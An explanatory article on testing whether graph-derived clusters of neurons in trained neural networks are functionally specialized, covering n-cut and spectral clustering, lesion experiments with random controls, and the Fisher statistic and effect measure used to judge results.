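# Lesion and feature-coherence tests of whether clusters of neurons are functionally specialized

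## What would it mean for a cluster of neurons to have a job of its own?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes on the sum, usually through a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well, without anyone assigning tasks to particular neurons. Researchers can treat the trained network as a graph and divide it into clusters, which are groups of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. A cluster found this way may or may not have a function of its own, and two families of tests check whether it does. Lesion tests disable a cluster and measure what the network can no longer do. Feature-coherence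 tests check whether the neurons in a cluster respond to the same features of the input.

The question comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In the doctoral dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) attributes the difficulty of this work to scale. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, and one neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, so reading a network neuron by neuron is impractical. People who read large computer programs manage by taking one module at a time. For this to work, a module must be separate enough to study alone and do something specific enough to describe, so Filan divides modularity into structural separation and functional specialization. The motive is partly safety, because a network can behave well in training and then competently pursue the wrong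 goal in new situations. Understanding its internal computation might let engineers predict this, but knowing which neurons are grouped by their connections would not help much if nobody could describe what those neurons do.

### From a network to a graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represent a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, as a graph. Each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and output units. Edges connect only neurons in adjacent layers, and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. The graph leaves out biases, which loses important information because a bias can determine whether a ReLU neuron ever becomes active.

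Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional. Each channel in a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, producing a map of where some pattern occurs. The recipe treats a whole channel as one neuron. A small grid of weights links each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in their grid. Where the network rescales its signals between layers (batch normalization), the recipe rescales the edges to match.

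Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, added a way to draw edges from neurons' activity. They run the network on a set of validation images, record each neuron's activation before the ReLU, and rank the images by that activation. The Spearman correlation between two neurons is the ordinary correlation between their rankings, so it picks up any relationship in which one activation consistently rises or falls with the other, even if the relationship isn't linear. The square of this correlation is the strength of the edge. The resulting graph is much denser than the weight graph, because neurons in the same layer, or many layers apart, can correlate without any direct connection. It also depends on the choice of images, whereas the weight graph requires no data. Both graphs discard signs, so a strongly negative link counts the same as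 a strongly positive one.

### Cutting the graph

A good clustering should cut little edge strength. The usual score is the normalized cut, or n-cut, which Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik proposed in 2000 for dividing images into segments. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If W(X, rest) stands for the total strength of the edges that leave group X, then for k groups

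n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

A low n-cut means the clusters are cleanly separated. Hod and colleagues include a factor of one half, so their values are half as large. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) explains the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick an edge end attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k.

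Take a graph of six neurons: inputs A1 and A2, hidden neurons B1 and B2, outputs C1 and C2. The edges A1–B1, B1–C1 and A2–B2 have strength 4. The edges B2–C2, A1–B2 and A2–B1 have strength 1. Three of the ways to cut this graph in two leave all the strong edges whole:

| Group split off from the rest | Strength cut | Volumes of the two sides | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1 | 1 and 29 | 1.03 |
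| A2, B2 | 3 | 11 and 19 | 0.43 |
| A2, B2, C2 | 2 | 12 and 18 | 0.28 |

Every other split cuts an edge of strength 4 and scores at least 0.53. A rule that minimized only the total strength of the cut edges would separate C2 from everything else, which isn't a useful grouping. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) notes that minimum cuts often separate a single node. The n-cut divides by volume, which penalizes tiny groups, so it picks out the two tracks that run from input to output. In plain words, an edge chosen at random leads out of its track with probability 0.14.

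Six neurons allow only 31 splits into two groups, few enough to try them all. For a network of realistic size, finding the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable, and researchers use an approximation, spectral clustering:

1. Write the edge strengths as a matrix A and the degrees as a diagonal matrix D, and form the graph Laplacian L = D − A.
2. Solve Lu = λDu and keep the k solutions with the smallest λ. Each solution u contains one number per neuron, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers.
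3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as a position in k-dimensional space, and let a standard algorithm, k-means, group the neurons that lie near each other.

To find two clusters, it is often enough to split the neurons by the sign of their values in the second solution. In the six-neuron graph, A1, B1 and C1 have the values 1.34, 2 and 2.68, and A2, B2 and C2 have the values −2.68, −3 and −4.02, so splitting by sign recovers the best cut. This isn't guaranteed in general. Von Luxburg describes a family of graphs on which a close relative of the method finds a cut that is worse than the best one by a factor that grows with the size of the graph. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters, k. Filan and colleagues used 12, and Hod and colleagues used 16 for small and medium networks and 32 for large ones.

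Most tests divide each cluster further into subclusters, each made up of the cluster's neurons in one layer (*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls these "sub-modules"). Whole clusters are so large that disabling one would seriously damage the network's performance whatever its neurons did. Early and late layers also learn different kinds of representation, so a fair comparison should be made within one layer.

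### Clusters in the wiring and clusters with functions

Even if the wiring of a trained network falls into clusters, it takes separate evidence to show that each cluster performs a comprehensible sub-task.

There is decent evidence of clusters in the wiring, though the effect is often modest. The 2020 paper trained small networks, pruned away 90% of their weights, divided them into four clusters, and compared each network with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies. So did seven of the ten trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The margins were small. The MNIST networks averaged an n-cut of 2.00, against 2.04 for the shuffled copies. With four clusters, an n-cut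 of 2 means that a randomly chosen edge leaves its cluster half the time, so the clusters are far from isolated. Filan and colleagues later found that large networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

None of these numbers measures what the neurons compute. An invented network of eight neurons illustrates how much the two claims can differ. Its task is to take two numbers, x and y, and output both unchanged. Its neurons only multiply and add, to keep the arithmetic simple.

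- The first hidden layer computes a₁ = 0.8x + 0.6y and b₁ = 0.6x − 0.8y.
- The second hidden layer computes a₂ = 5a₁ and b₂ = 5b₁.
- The outputs are 0.16a₂ + 0.12b₂, which equals x, and 0.12a₂ − 0.16b₂, which equals y.

The best two-way cut puts the input x, the two a neurons and the output for x on one side and everything else on the other. Its n-cut is 0.22, so this network splits into two clusters more cleanly than the six-neuron graph did.

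Disabling a₁ and a₂ turns the report of x into 0.36x − 0.48y and the report of y into −0.48x + 0.64y, so both are wrong. Disabling b₁ and b₂ instead also makes both reports wrong. The task has two obvious sub-tasks, reporting x and reporting y, and each depends on both clusters. Saying that the a neurons have the job of computing 0.8x + 0.6y would only restate their weights.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that a trained network can have moderately high structural modularity but almost no functional modularity.

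The invented network's handling of x and its handling of y are still perfectly separable, though not neuron by neuron, because a suitable rotation of the pair (a, b) gives back x and y. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that real networks are often like this, with separate computations in separate subspaces (directions that mix many neurons) while individual neurons take part in several computations at once. As proof they require double dissociation, a criterion from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. If they are right, finding that a set of neuron clusters is not specialized leaves open whether the network's computation is modular in some other basis.

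### The ideal case and its two proxies

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "functional specialization" when a function consistently recruits only one part of a system, and "modularity" when that specialization is very pronounced. Hod and colleagues use a narrower notion, local specialization, which is the degree to which particular groups of neurons each carry out a comprehensible sub-task of the overall task. Local specialization is hard to measure because a person has to judge whether a sub-task is comprehensible, and no one can examine every cluster of every network.

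Their way round the problem starts from an idealized network, whose groups of neurons meet three conditions:

- the network needs each sub-task in order to perform well;
- only one group carries out each sub-task;
- each group carries out only one sub-task.

Suppose each group of neurons performs a sub-task that the network needs and that no other group performs. Removing a group then removes its sub-task, and accuracy falls. Hod and colleagues call such a group important, and they measure importance by how much overall accuracy falls when the group is lesioned, meaning disabled without retraining the network. The argument requires both conditions, because another group that could do the same sub-task might make up for the loss, and accuracy wouldn't fall if the network didn't need the sub-task.

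Coherence is how consistently the neurons in a group are associated with the same feature or class of input. Researchers commonly interpret neurons as feature detectors, which become active when some feature is present in the input. If a group carries out only one sub-task, its neurons should tend to respond to the features that matter for that sub-task, so the group should be coherent.

Hod and colleagues, for example, trained multilayer perceptrons on images that each showed two handwritten digits side by side, squeezed to half width. The correct answer was the sum of the digits modulo 10. A sensible way to solve this is to read each digit separately and combine them later. When the researchers clustered the first-layer neurons and mapped which pixels were associated with each cluster's activity, almost every cluster was associated more strongly with one half of the image than the other.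 Random groups of the same size showed less of this imbalance.

Importance and coherence are only proxies for specialization. The reasoning above starts with an ideal network and works out what the measurements would be, but a tester has only the measurements and must infer specialization from them. That inference can fail. In the eight-neuron network, both clusters are important because disabling either ruins the output, yet neither has a sub-task to itself. Coherence can also give false positives. A group of near-identical neurons would be highly coherent, but knowing about the group would teach us little more than knowing what one of its neurons does. Hod and colleagues concede that they have no assurance that the proxies reliably track specialization of a kind humans can understand. Their methods also do not identify the sub-task. They present the tests as a way to find clusters that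 deserve a closer look, and that seems the right way to interpret a pass.

### Where the tests came from

Sorting a trained network's neurons into groups predates these proxies. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017; journal version 2018), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino grouped the neurons in each layer by how similar their connections to the neighbouring layers were. Neurons in the same layer do not connect to each other, so looking for densely linked groups within a layer would have been pointless.

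The same team then asked what the groups do. In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018, journal version 2019), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino replaced a group's outputs with their averages over the training data and measured how much each network output changed. They also replaced each input variable with its average and measured how much the group's activity changed. On artificial data from three independent networks, the method found three groups per layer, each tied only to its own inputs and outputs. The results were less clear for pictures of ten simple shapes. Several groups in one layer used similar parts of the image or contributed to similar outputs, and the researchers found it hard to say what any one of them was specifically for. In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (2018), Watanabe instead grouped neurons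 by their correlations with the inputs and outputs, so that function defined the groups from the start.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* introduced spectral clustering of the weight graph in 2020. It shows that trained networks cluster better than the same networks with their weights shuffled, but says that the functional significance of this "remains to be shown". It also reports a first round of lesions, and warns that a technique offering a little transparency could give false assurance if people thought it offered a lot. Two 2021 papers have since replaced it.

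Filan and colleagues studied the wiring. They suspected that clusters arise when parts of a network compute different things independently, and tested this with side-by-side images like the ones described above. Networks that had to add two different digits were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks that saw the same digit class twice, but no more clusterable in absolute terms. Hod and colleagues, in a paper they revised in 2022, studied function by comparing each subcluster with random, equally sized sets of neurons from the same layer.

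## How is a cluster lesioned, and what did the first lesions show?

The comparison with random sets of neurons goes back to a small experiment in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. The researchers disabled parts of one trained network's clusters, one at a time, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. The network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and sorted the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST into ten classes. They trained it for 20 passes through the data, then for 20 more while pruning 90% of its weights.

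They also trained it with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step (here, each with probability one half). Dropout made the wiring more clustered. Ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained with it had an average n-cut of 1.73, against 1.88 for ten trained without it. Dropout also trains a network to work with random neurons missing, which matters for the controls.

For the lesions, the researchers divided the network into 10 clusters rather than the 4 they had used to measure its wiring, because they wanted a finer division. Most clusters did not have neurons in every hidden layer, so there were 24 subclusters. A label such as 1-3 means the part of cluster 3 in hidden layer 1.

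Whole clusters would have been too large to lesion. Cluster 2, for example, contains 46% of the second hidden layer, 53% of the third and 41% of the fourth.

### The procedure

For each subcluster, the researchers did the following:

1. They set all the weights coming into its neurons to zero and left the rest of the network alone.
2. They ran the damaged network on the test images, without retraining it, and subtracted its accuracy from that of the intact network.
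3. They picked the same number of neurons at random from the same layer, lesioned those instead, and measured the loss again. They repeated this 100 times.

The test set has 10,000 images, so a drop of one percentage point means that the network gets 100 fewer images right.

Zeroing a neuron's incoming weights doesn't fully remove the neuron, because its bias remains. A ReLU neuron with a bias of 0.3 then outputs 0.3 for every image, and one with a negative bias outputs zero. In both cases the output no longer depends on the image, so it can't help distinguish a shirt from a coat, but a positive constant still reaches the next layer. In their later experiments, Hod and colleagues describe the lesion as zeroing the weights into or out of the neurons. Zeroing the outgoing weights also removes the constant.

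A subcluster counted as important if it contained at least 5% of the neurons in its layer and lesioning it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. The reduction also had to be larger than in all 100 of its random controls.

### One lesion at a time

Nine of the 24 subclusters met all three criteria:

| Subcluster | Share of its layer | Accuracy lost (points) | Average loss, random controls |
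|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3 | 24.5% | 18.70 | 0.37 |
| 1-5 | 31.9% | 10.24 | 0.52 |
| 1-0 | 25.0% | 5.52 | 0.34 |
| 3-2 | 52.7% | 4.33 | −0.19 |
| 2-2 | 46.1% | 3.50 | 0.42 |
| 4-2 | 41.4% | 2.79 | 0.76 |
| 4-9 | 16.0% | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| 3-8 | 23.4% | 1.27 | −0.15 |
| 1-1 | 12.3% | 1.05 | 0.11 |

A negative number means accuracy rose. Networks of this kind averaged 86.9% on the test set, so losing 18.7 points would leave a typical network at about 68%.

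Lesioning five of the other 15 subclusters did more damage than lesioning any of their controls, but lowered accuracy by less than one point. Four subclusters were large enough but failed both of the other criteria. The remaining six were too small, but lesioning them barely changed accuracy anyway. The most damaging of these six lesions lowered it by 0.05 points, and the other five raised it very slightly.

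A subcluster that was no different from a random set would beat all 100 of its controls about once in 101 tries. Eighteen subclusters were large enough to count, so we would expect about 0.2 of them to do this by chance, but 14 did. The clustering algorithm used only the weights, with no images or accuracy figures, yet it found sets of neurons whose removal reduced accuracy far more than removing random sets did. This is decent evidence that the wiring is related to function, although it comes from a single network.

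The split between nine "important" subclusters and five that were merely significant deserves less weight, because it depends on where the researchers set the threshold. Subcluster 1-1 cleared the one-point threshold by five images. Lesioning subcluster 3-7 lowered accuracy by 0.85 points, just missing the threshold, even though lesioning random sets of the same size in its layer slightly improved accuracy. Subcluster 4-8 failed more clearly, since it contains 22% of the last hidden layer and five of its 100 random controls still did at least as much damage. Filan similarly says of the later, larger experiments that clustering finds important groups, but not every group it finds is important.

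Subcluster size doesn't explain how much damage a lesion does. Subclusters 1-3 and 1-0 each contain about a quarter of the first layer, but lesioning 1-3 does more than three times as much damage as lesioning 1-0.

The first-layer results rule out the simplest version of the idea that some subclusters matter more because they contain more important neurons. If each neuron contributed a fixed amount to accuracy, whatever else was missing, some subclusters would do more damage than their random controls and others less. Because the subclusters together make up the whole layer, these differences would cancel, and the total damage would roughly equal the total from random sets of the same sizes. The accuracy drops from lesioning the six first-layer subclusters add up to 35.5 points, compared with 1.4 for their random controls, so the damage must come from losing particular neurons together.

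That still doesn't prove that the neurons in a subcluster share a function. Damage might increase more than proportionally with the strength of the connections lost, so removing a set with many strongly connected neurons would do disproportionate harm. The controls match the subcluster in size and layer, but not necessarily in how strongly their neurons are connected. Controls matched for connection strength would help separate the two explanations.

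Dropout probably also makes the test easier to pass. This network was trained with a random half of its neurons missing, so random lesions unsurprisingly did little harm. Lesioning 46% of the second layer at random lowered accuracy by 0.42 points on average, and lesioning 53% of the third layer at random raised it by 0.19 points. Training did not prepare the network for losing a whole subcluster at once. The gap between subclusters and controls therefore reflects both how much the network depends on the subclusters and how well it tolerates scattered losses.

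None of these numbers shows what a subcluster does. A loss of 18.7 points means that the network got 1,870 fewer images right without 1-3, but it doesn't show which images they were or what 1-3 had contributed to getting them right. The researchers wrote that their paper "provides almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'", and that they could not yet infer any aspect of the network's behaviour from these techniques.

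### Two lesions at a time

The researchers then asked how the important subclusters depend on each other. They lesioned them in pairs, always from different layers, which gives 28 pairs. If ℓ(X) is the accuracy lost by lesioning X alone, and ℓ(X ∪ Y) is the accuracy lost by lesioning both, then the extra damage from lesioning Y when X is already gone is

δ(Y, X) = ℓ(X ∪ Y) − ℓ(X).

They called Y important conditioned on X if the extra damage δ(Y, X) was more than one point and if, with X lesioned, losing Y did more damage than losing any of 50 random sets of neurons of the same size from Y's layer. They applied the same tests to X with Y lesioned.

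The results for five of the pairs, in rounded percentage points, show how varied the outcomes were:

| Pair (earlier, later) | Earlier alone | Later alone | Both | Extra damage from the later one | Later one important, given the earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-5, 2-2 | 10.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 0.2 | no |
| 1-0, 2-2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 20.1 | 14.6 | yes |
| 1-3, 3-8 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 17.8 | −0.9 | no |
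| 2-2, 4-2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | no |
| 3-2, 4-2 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 24.2 | 19.9 | no |

Lesioning cluster 2-2 alone causes a drop of 3.5 points, but lesioning it when 1-5 is already gone causes a further drop of only 0.2 points. The researchers think 2-2 gets its information from 1-5 and so has nothing useful to pass on without it.

After subcluster 1-0 is lesioned, lesioning 2-2 causes a further drop of 14.6 points. The two separate lesions cause drops of 5.5 and 3.5 points, 9 in total, but the double lesion causes a drop of 20. Each subcluster seems to compensate for part of the other's loss, which neither single lesion reveals.

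The sum of the two separate losses was within one point of the combined loss in only nine of the 28 pairs. The double lesion did more damage than the sum in 13 pairs and less in six. So a subcluster's importance depends on what else is still working.

### Can the damage be turned into a map?

The researchers used these results to draw a dependency graph, a diagram of which subclusters send information to which. They considered an important subcluster X in an earlier layer and another, Y, in a later one:

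- If Y is no longer important once X is gone, they conjectured that all the information sent to Y comes from X. Otherwise, losing Y would still destroy useful signals from elsewhere.
- If X is no longer important once Y is gone, they conjectured that all the information from X goes to Y. Otherwise, losing X would still disrupt other parts of the network.

In either case they drew a link between the two. Their table of results gives 17 links. They noted that the parts of cluster 2 in successive layers were linked to each other, as one would expect of a cluster with strong internal connections.

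This inference is weak even in principle. Suppose a network recognizes a boot only when one group of neurons detects a sole and a separate group, one layer later, detects a tall shaft, and the two groups exchange no information. Lesioning either group makes the network miss every boot, so lesioning both does no additional damage. By the rule, this would mean that the groups are linked and that all of the shaft group's information came from the sole group. But the lesions show only that the network needs both groups for the same images.

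A missing link isn't very informative either. The rule tests for exclusive connections, where everything Y receives comes from X or everything X sends goes to Y. If X sends half of its output to Y and half elsewhere, X and Y can both remain important, and the graph shows no link between them.

The links also vary a lot in quality. In eight of the 17, removing the "unimportant" subcluster still lowered accuracy by more than one additional point. It counted as unimportant only because removing at least one of the 50 random sets lowered accuracy as much. The most extreme case is the pair 3-2 and 4-2. With 3-2 gone, removing 4-2 lowers accuracy by another 19.9 points, yet 4-2 counts as unimportant. The rule therefore draws a link, even though the argument for drawing it was that losing 4-2 would no longer reduce accuracy. A more natural reading is that the network becomes fragile without 3-2,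 and that losing some other sets of 4-2's size from the last hidden layer would hurt it just as badly.

All three links within cluster 2 are of this kind. The link between 2-2 and 4-2 is especially odd, because lesioning both reduces performance by 6.3 points, exactly the sum of their separate effects. If anything, this suggests that the two subclusters contribute independently. So there is very little support for the agreement between the dependency graph and the clusters, which the researchers found encouraging.

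Three more links come from subcluster 1-1, which had barely qualified as important. The performance drop from lesioning it shrinks from 1.05 points to 0.7 once 2-2 is removed, and to about 1.0 once 3-8 or 4-2 is removed. Under the rule, each of these tiny changes is taken to mean that everything 1-1 sends goes to the other subcluster.

In the remaining six links, the second lesion clearly did less damage than it would have done alone, which is the pattern the argument depends on. But the rule can't be right about all six. Subcluster 3-8 stops being important if either 1-0 or 1-3 is gone. Under the rule, 3-8 would get all of its information from 1-0 and also all of it from 1-3, though these are separate sets of neurons in the same layer. (The full set of 17 adds 1-5 as a third sole source.) More plausibly, 3-8 combines signals from several places and is of little use when any of them is missing.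 That would be a real dependency, but a weaker one than the rule implies.

If 2-2 gets all its information from 1-5, then lesioning 1-5 should make the activations of 2-2 the same for every image. Anyone with the network could record those activations, which would be a more direct test than measuring accuracy. The two subclusters are in adjacent layers, so one could also check the weights for substantial inputs to 2-2 from the rest of the first layer.

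### A network small enough to lesion exhaustively

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) examined how far one can trust a causal picture built from lesions. It used a much smaller network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network's wiring. The network took in 12 numbers that summarized two frames of the game and chose among six actions. It played poorly but had clearly learned something, since it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human.

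They first lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections made almost no difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Lesioning only whole neurons would therefore have suggested that neuron 0 was unimportant.

They then lesioned many combinations of elements and calculated each element's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the members of a group. An element's Shapley value is the difference it makes to performance, averaged over the possible orders of removing the elements. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential neuron in the network.

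We can apply the same idea to a pair of subclusters in the Fashion-MNIST network by treating the pair as the whole group. Lesioning subcluster 2-2 loses 3.5 points if it is done before lesioning 1-0 and 14.6 if it is done after, an average of about 9. For 1-0, the two losses are 5.5 and 16.6, an average of about 11. The averages add up to the 20 points lost when both are lesioned. When 2-2 is paired with 1-5, however, the average loss for 2-2 is less than 2 points. A proper Shapley value would average over combinations of all 24 subclusters. There are almost 17 million of these, so one would have to sample them, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000 random orderings.

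Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs of elements in which lesioning the second partly undid the harm of lesioning the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect when it occurs in brains. It makes single lesions hard to interpret, because an element can look necessary when the harm comes from how the rest of the system behaves without it.

The Fashion-MNIST results show the same effect on a small scale. When either 1-3 or 1-0 has already been lesioned, lesioning 3-8 as well raises accuracy by 0.9 points, or about 90 images. This may be because 3-8 sends misleading signals when its usual inputs fail. If so, 3-8 does depend on the first layer, and the dependency graph correctly links them, though not for the reason stated in the rule.

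Lesioning one part at a time gave misleading results even in the Space Invaders network, which had only a few dozen parts. This should lower confidence in a map based on 28 double lesions of a network with a thousand hidden neurons. The comparison is limited, because playing Space Invaders is very different from classifying images, and the game network had loops, which the image network lacks.

In later work, Hod and colleagues, who include four of the five researchers behind the 2020 experiment, did not continue the map. They kept the single lesions and the random controls, but they state that their method does not identify relationships between groups of neurons. They also stopped classifying each subcluster as important or unimportant, and instead tested whether the single lesions to a network's subclusters, considered together, did more damage than chance would predict.

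## How do you tell a specialized cluster from a lucky one?

If researchers lesion enough groups of neurons, lesioning some will do more damage than lesioning others, even if the groups are random. A subcluster that beats its controls may have a function of its own, or it may have beaten them by chance. Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of their paper on local specialization. For every measure of importance and coherence, they ranked each subcluster against random ones and combined the ranks.

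### From a rank to a percentile

For each subcluster, Hod and colleagues drew 19 random subclusters as controls. They left out subclusters with only one neuron and those that filled their whole layer, since any random group of that size would contain the same neurons.

If a subcluster is no different from a random group, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. When b of the 19 controls score higher than the subcluster, its percentile is (b + 0.5)/20. A subcluster that scores higher than every control gets 0.025, and one that scores lower than every control gets 0.975, so a low percentile suggests specialization. For measures on which a low value suggests specialization, the researchers reverse the ranking.

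The extra half centres the percentiles on 0.5. Without it, a subcluster that beat every control would have a percentile of zero, and the next step would fail because zero has no logarithm. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) also points out that trying only some of the possible random draws can't justify a probability of zero.

The p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance, is twice the percentile of 0.025. It is 0.05 because one random group in 20 would beat 19 others. The formula in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the same value. It is (b + 1)/(w + 1), where w is the number of random draws and b is the number that do at least as well as the cluster. Statisticians call the centred version, 0.025, a mid-p-value because it lies halfway between the chance of doing at least this well and the chance of doing better.

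Comparing a single subcluster with 19 controls can't provide strong evidence that it is specialized. In a network with 50 subclusters, two or three should beat all their controls even if the clustering is no better than random, so the evidence has to come from the whole set of subclusters.

### The Fisher statistic

To combine the percentiles p₁, …, pₙ of a network's n subclusters, Hod and colleagues adapted a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for combining p-values:

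Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Each subcluster contributes −ln p, which rises steeply as p approaches zero:

| Controls beaten | Percentile | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| 18 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 17 | 0.125 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.03 |

If the results are due to chance alone, all 20 percentiles are equally likely, so the expected value of the statistic is the average of their 20 contributions, 19.66/20 = 0.98. If percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1, the average would be exactly 1. Most of the difference comes from the steep end of the curve, where continuous percentiles between 0 and 0.05 would contribute 4.00 on average instead of 3.69.

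To get a p-value for the network, the researchers multiply the Fisher statistic by 2n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, the distribution it would follow by chance if the percentiles were independent and continuous. With more subclusters, the statistic can be closer to 0.98 and still be significant. A network with 10 subclusters needs a Fisher statistic of about 1.57 to pass at the 5% level, while one with 50 needs about 1.24.

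Hod and colleagues call this test conservative, meaning that its false alarm rate is below the nominal rate. This has good theoretical support if the percentiles are independent. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, proved that Fisher's method is conservative for a large enough number of independent, identically distributed mid-p-values. Contador and Wu (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values*, showed for a similar adjustment that coarse p-values make the combined statistic vary less than the chi-squared distribution assumes. With 19 controls, the variance of each percentile's contribution to the statistic is 0.85 instead of 1. For 50 independent subclusters, this gives a false alarm rate of roughly 3% at the nominal 5% level.

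### Five networks and 80 tests

Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of the smaller networks, differing only in their random starting points and the randomness of training. They averaged the five p-values and calculated how often the mean of five random numbers between 0 and 1 would be that low. This method favors consistent results, so five p-values of 0.2 give a pooled p-value of 0.008, while one tiny p-value and four of 0.5 give about 0.22. They used only one pretrained copy of each ImageNet network, so those results can't show how much a second training run would differ.

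Hod and colleagues ran 80 tests (four measures, each on five kinds of network clustered in four ways). At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about four passes, so they had to allow for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes what can happen without such a correction. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found significant activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them.

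They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/80. Here k was 40, so the cut-off was 0.025 and 40 of the 80 tests passed. Filan explains that the procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of passes that are false alarms. A rate of 5% would mean about two false alarms among the 40.

That guarantee assumes independent tests, but many of these tests used the same trained networks. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, note that unrestricted dependence between tests can inflate the false discovery rate by a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of tests, or 4.4 for 80 tests. Most of the passing p-values were tiny, so 35 of the 40 would still pass if the cut-off were recalculated to correct for that inflation.

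### The effect measure

The percentiles show only which groups did better, not by how much. In the Fashion-MNIST network from 2020, lesioning subcluster 1-3 did almost 18 times as much damage as lesioning 1-1, but both would get the same percentile because each did more damage than any of its random controls.

Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure. If x is a subcluster's value and m is the mean of its random controls, they calculate

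2x/(x + m)

and average this over the subclusters. The result should lie between 0 and 2. A subcluster that exactly matches the mean of its controls gets 1, and one with 10% more gets about 1.05. They preferred this formula to the plain ratio x/m because the ratio would require dividing by zero whenever the random lesions did no damage on average.

The formula compresses large differences. Lesioning subcluster 1-3 did about 50 times as much damage as lesioning its average control, which would score 1.96. Lesioning subcluster 1-1 did less than 10 times as much damage as its average control and would still score 1.81.

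### When the two statistics disagree

In a hypothetical network with five subclusters, lesioning either of two subclusters does more damage than lesioning any of its controls, and twice as much as lesioning its average control. Lesioning any of the other three does no damage, which is less than lesioning any of its controls does.

| Subclusters | Value x | Percentile | Contribution to Fisher statistic | 2x/(x + m) |
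|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2m | 0.025 | 3.69 each | 1.33 each |
| C, D and E | 0 | 0.975 | 0.03 each | 0 each |
| Average of all five | 0.8m | | 1.49 | 0.53 |

The Fisher statistic is well above 0.98, which suggests specialization, but the effect measure is well below 1, which suggests the opposite. These results are compatible because the Fisher statistic tests whether unusually many subclusters stand out from random groups, while the effect measure measures whether the typical subcluster does. Five subclusters would be too few for a significant result, with a p-value of about 0.14, but fifty in the same proportions would give about 0.001. Real networks can show the same pattern. Hod and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, clustered by weights, had a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.68 for importance.

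They count a high Fisher statistic with a low effect measure as a positive result, since the clustering has found at least some subclusters worth examining. That is reasonable for a screening tool, but it would be a poor basis for saying that clusters in general are specialized. The Fisher statistic would exceed its chance value even if 73% of the subclusters scored worse than every control, as long as the other 27% scored better than every control.

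The formula also makes the Fisher statistic rise whenever subclusters are more varied than random groups, even if they are no better on average. Hod and colleagues do not discuss this problem. Suppose half the neurons in a layer are idle, and the damage from a lesion is proportional to the number of active neurons it removes. A clustering algorithm that separates idle neurons from active ones will produce some subclusters with x = 2m and others with x = 0. With equal numbers of each, and groups large enough that random ones are always mixed, the Fisher statistic is 1.86. This result reflects the separation of active neurons from idle ones and does not show that any active group has its own sub-task.

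### Why chance doesn't give an effect measure of 1

In the idle-neuron example, the effect measure is 0.67, although lesioning the subclusters does exactly as much damage on average as lesioning random groups, which might suggest a value of 1. This bias is also a deduction from the formula; Hod and colleagues do not report it.

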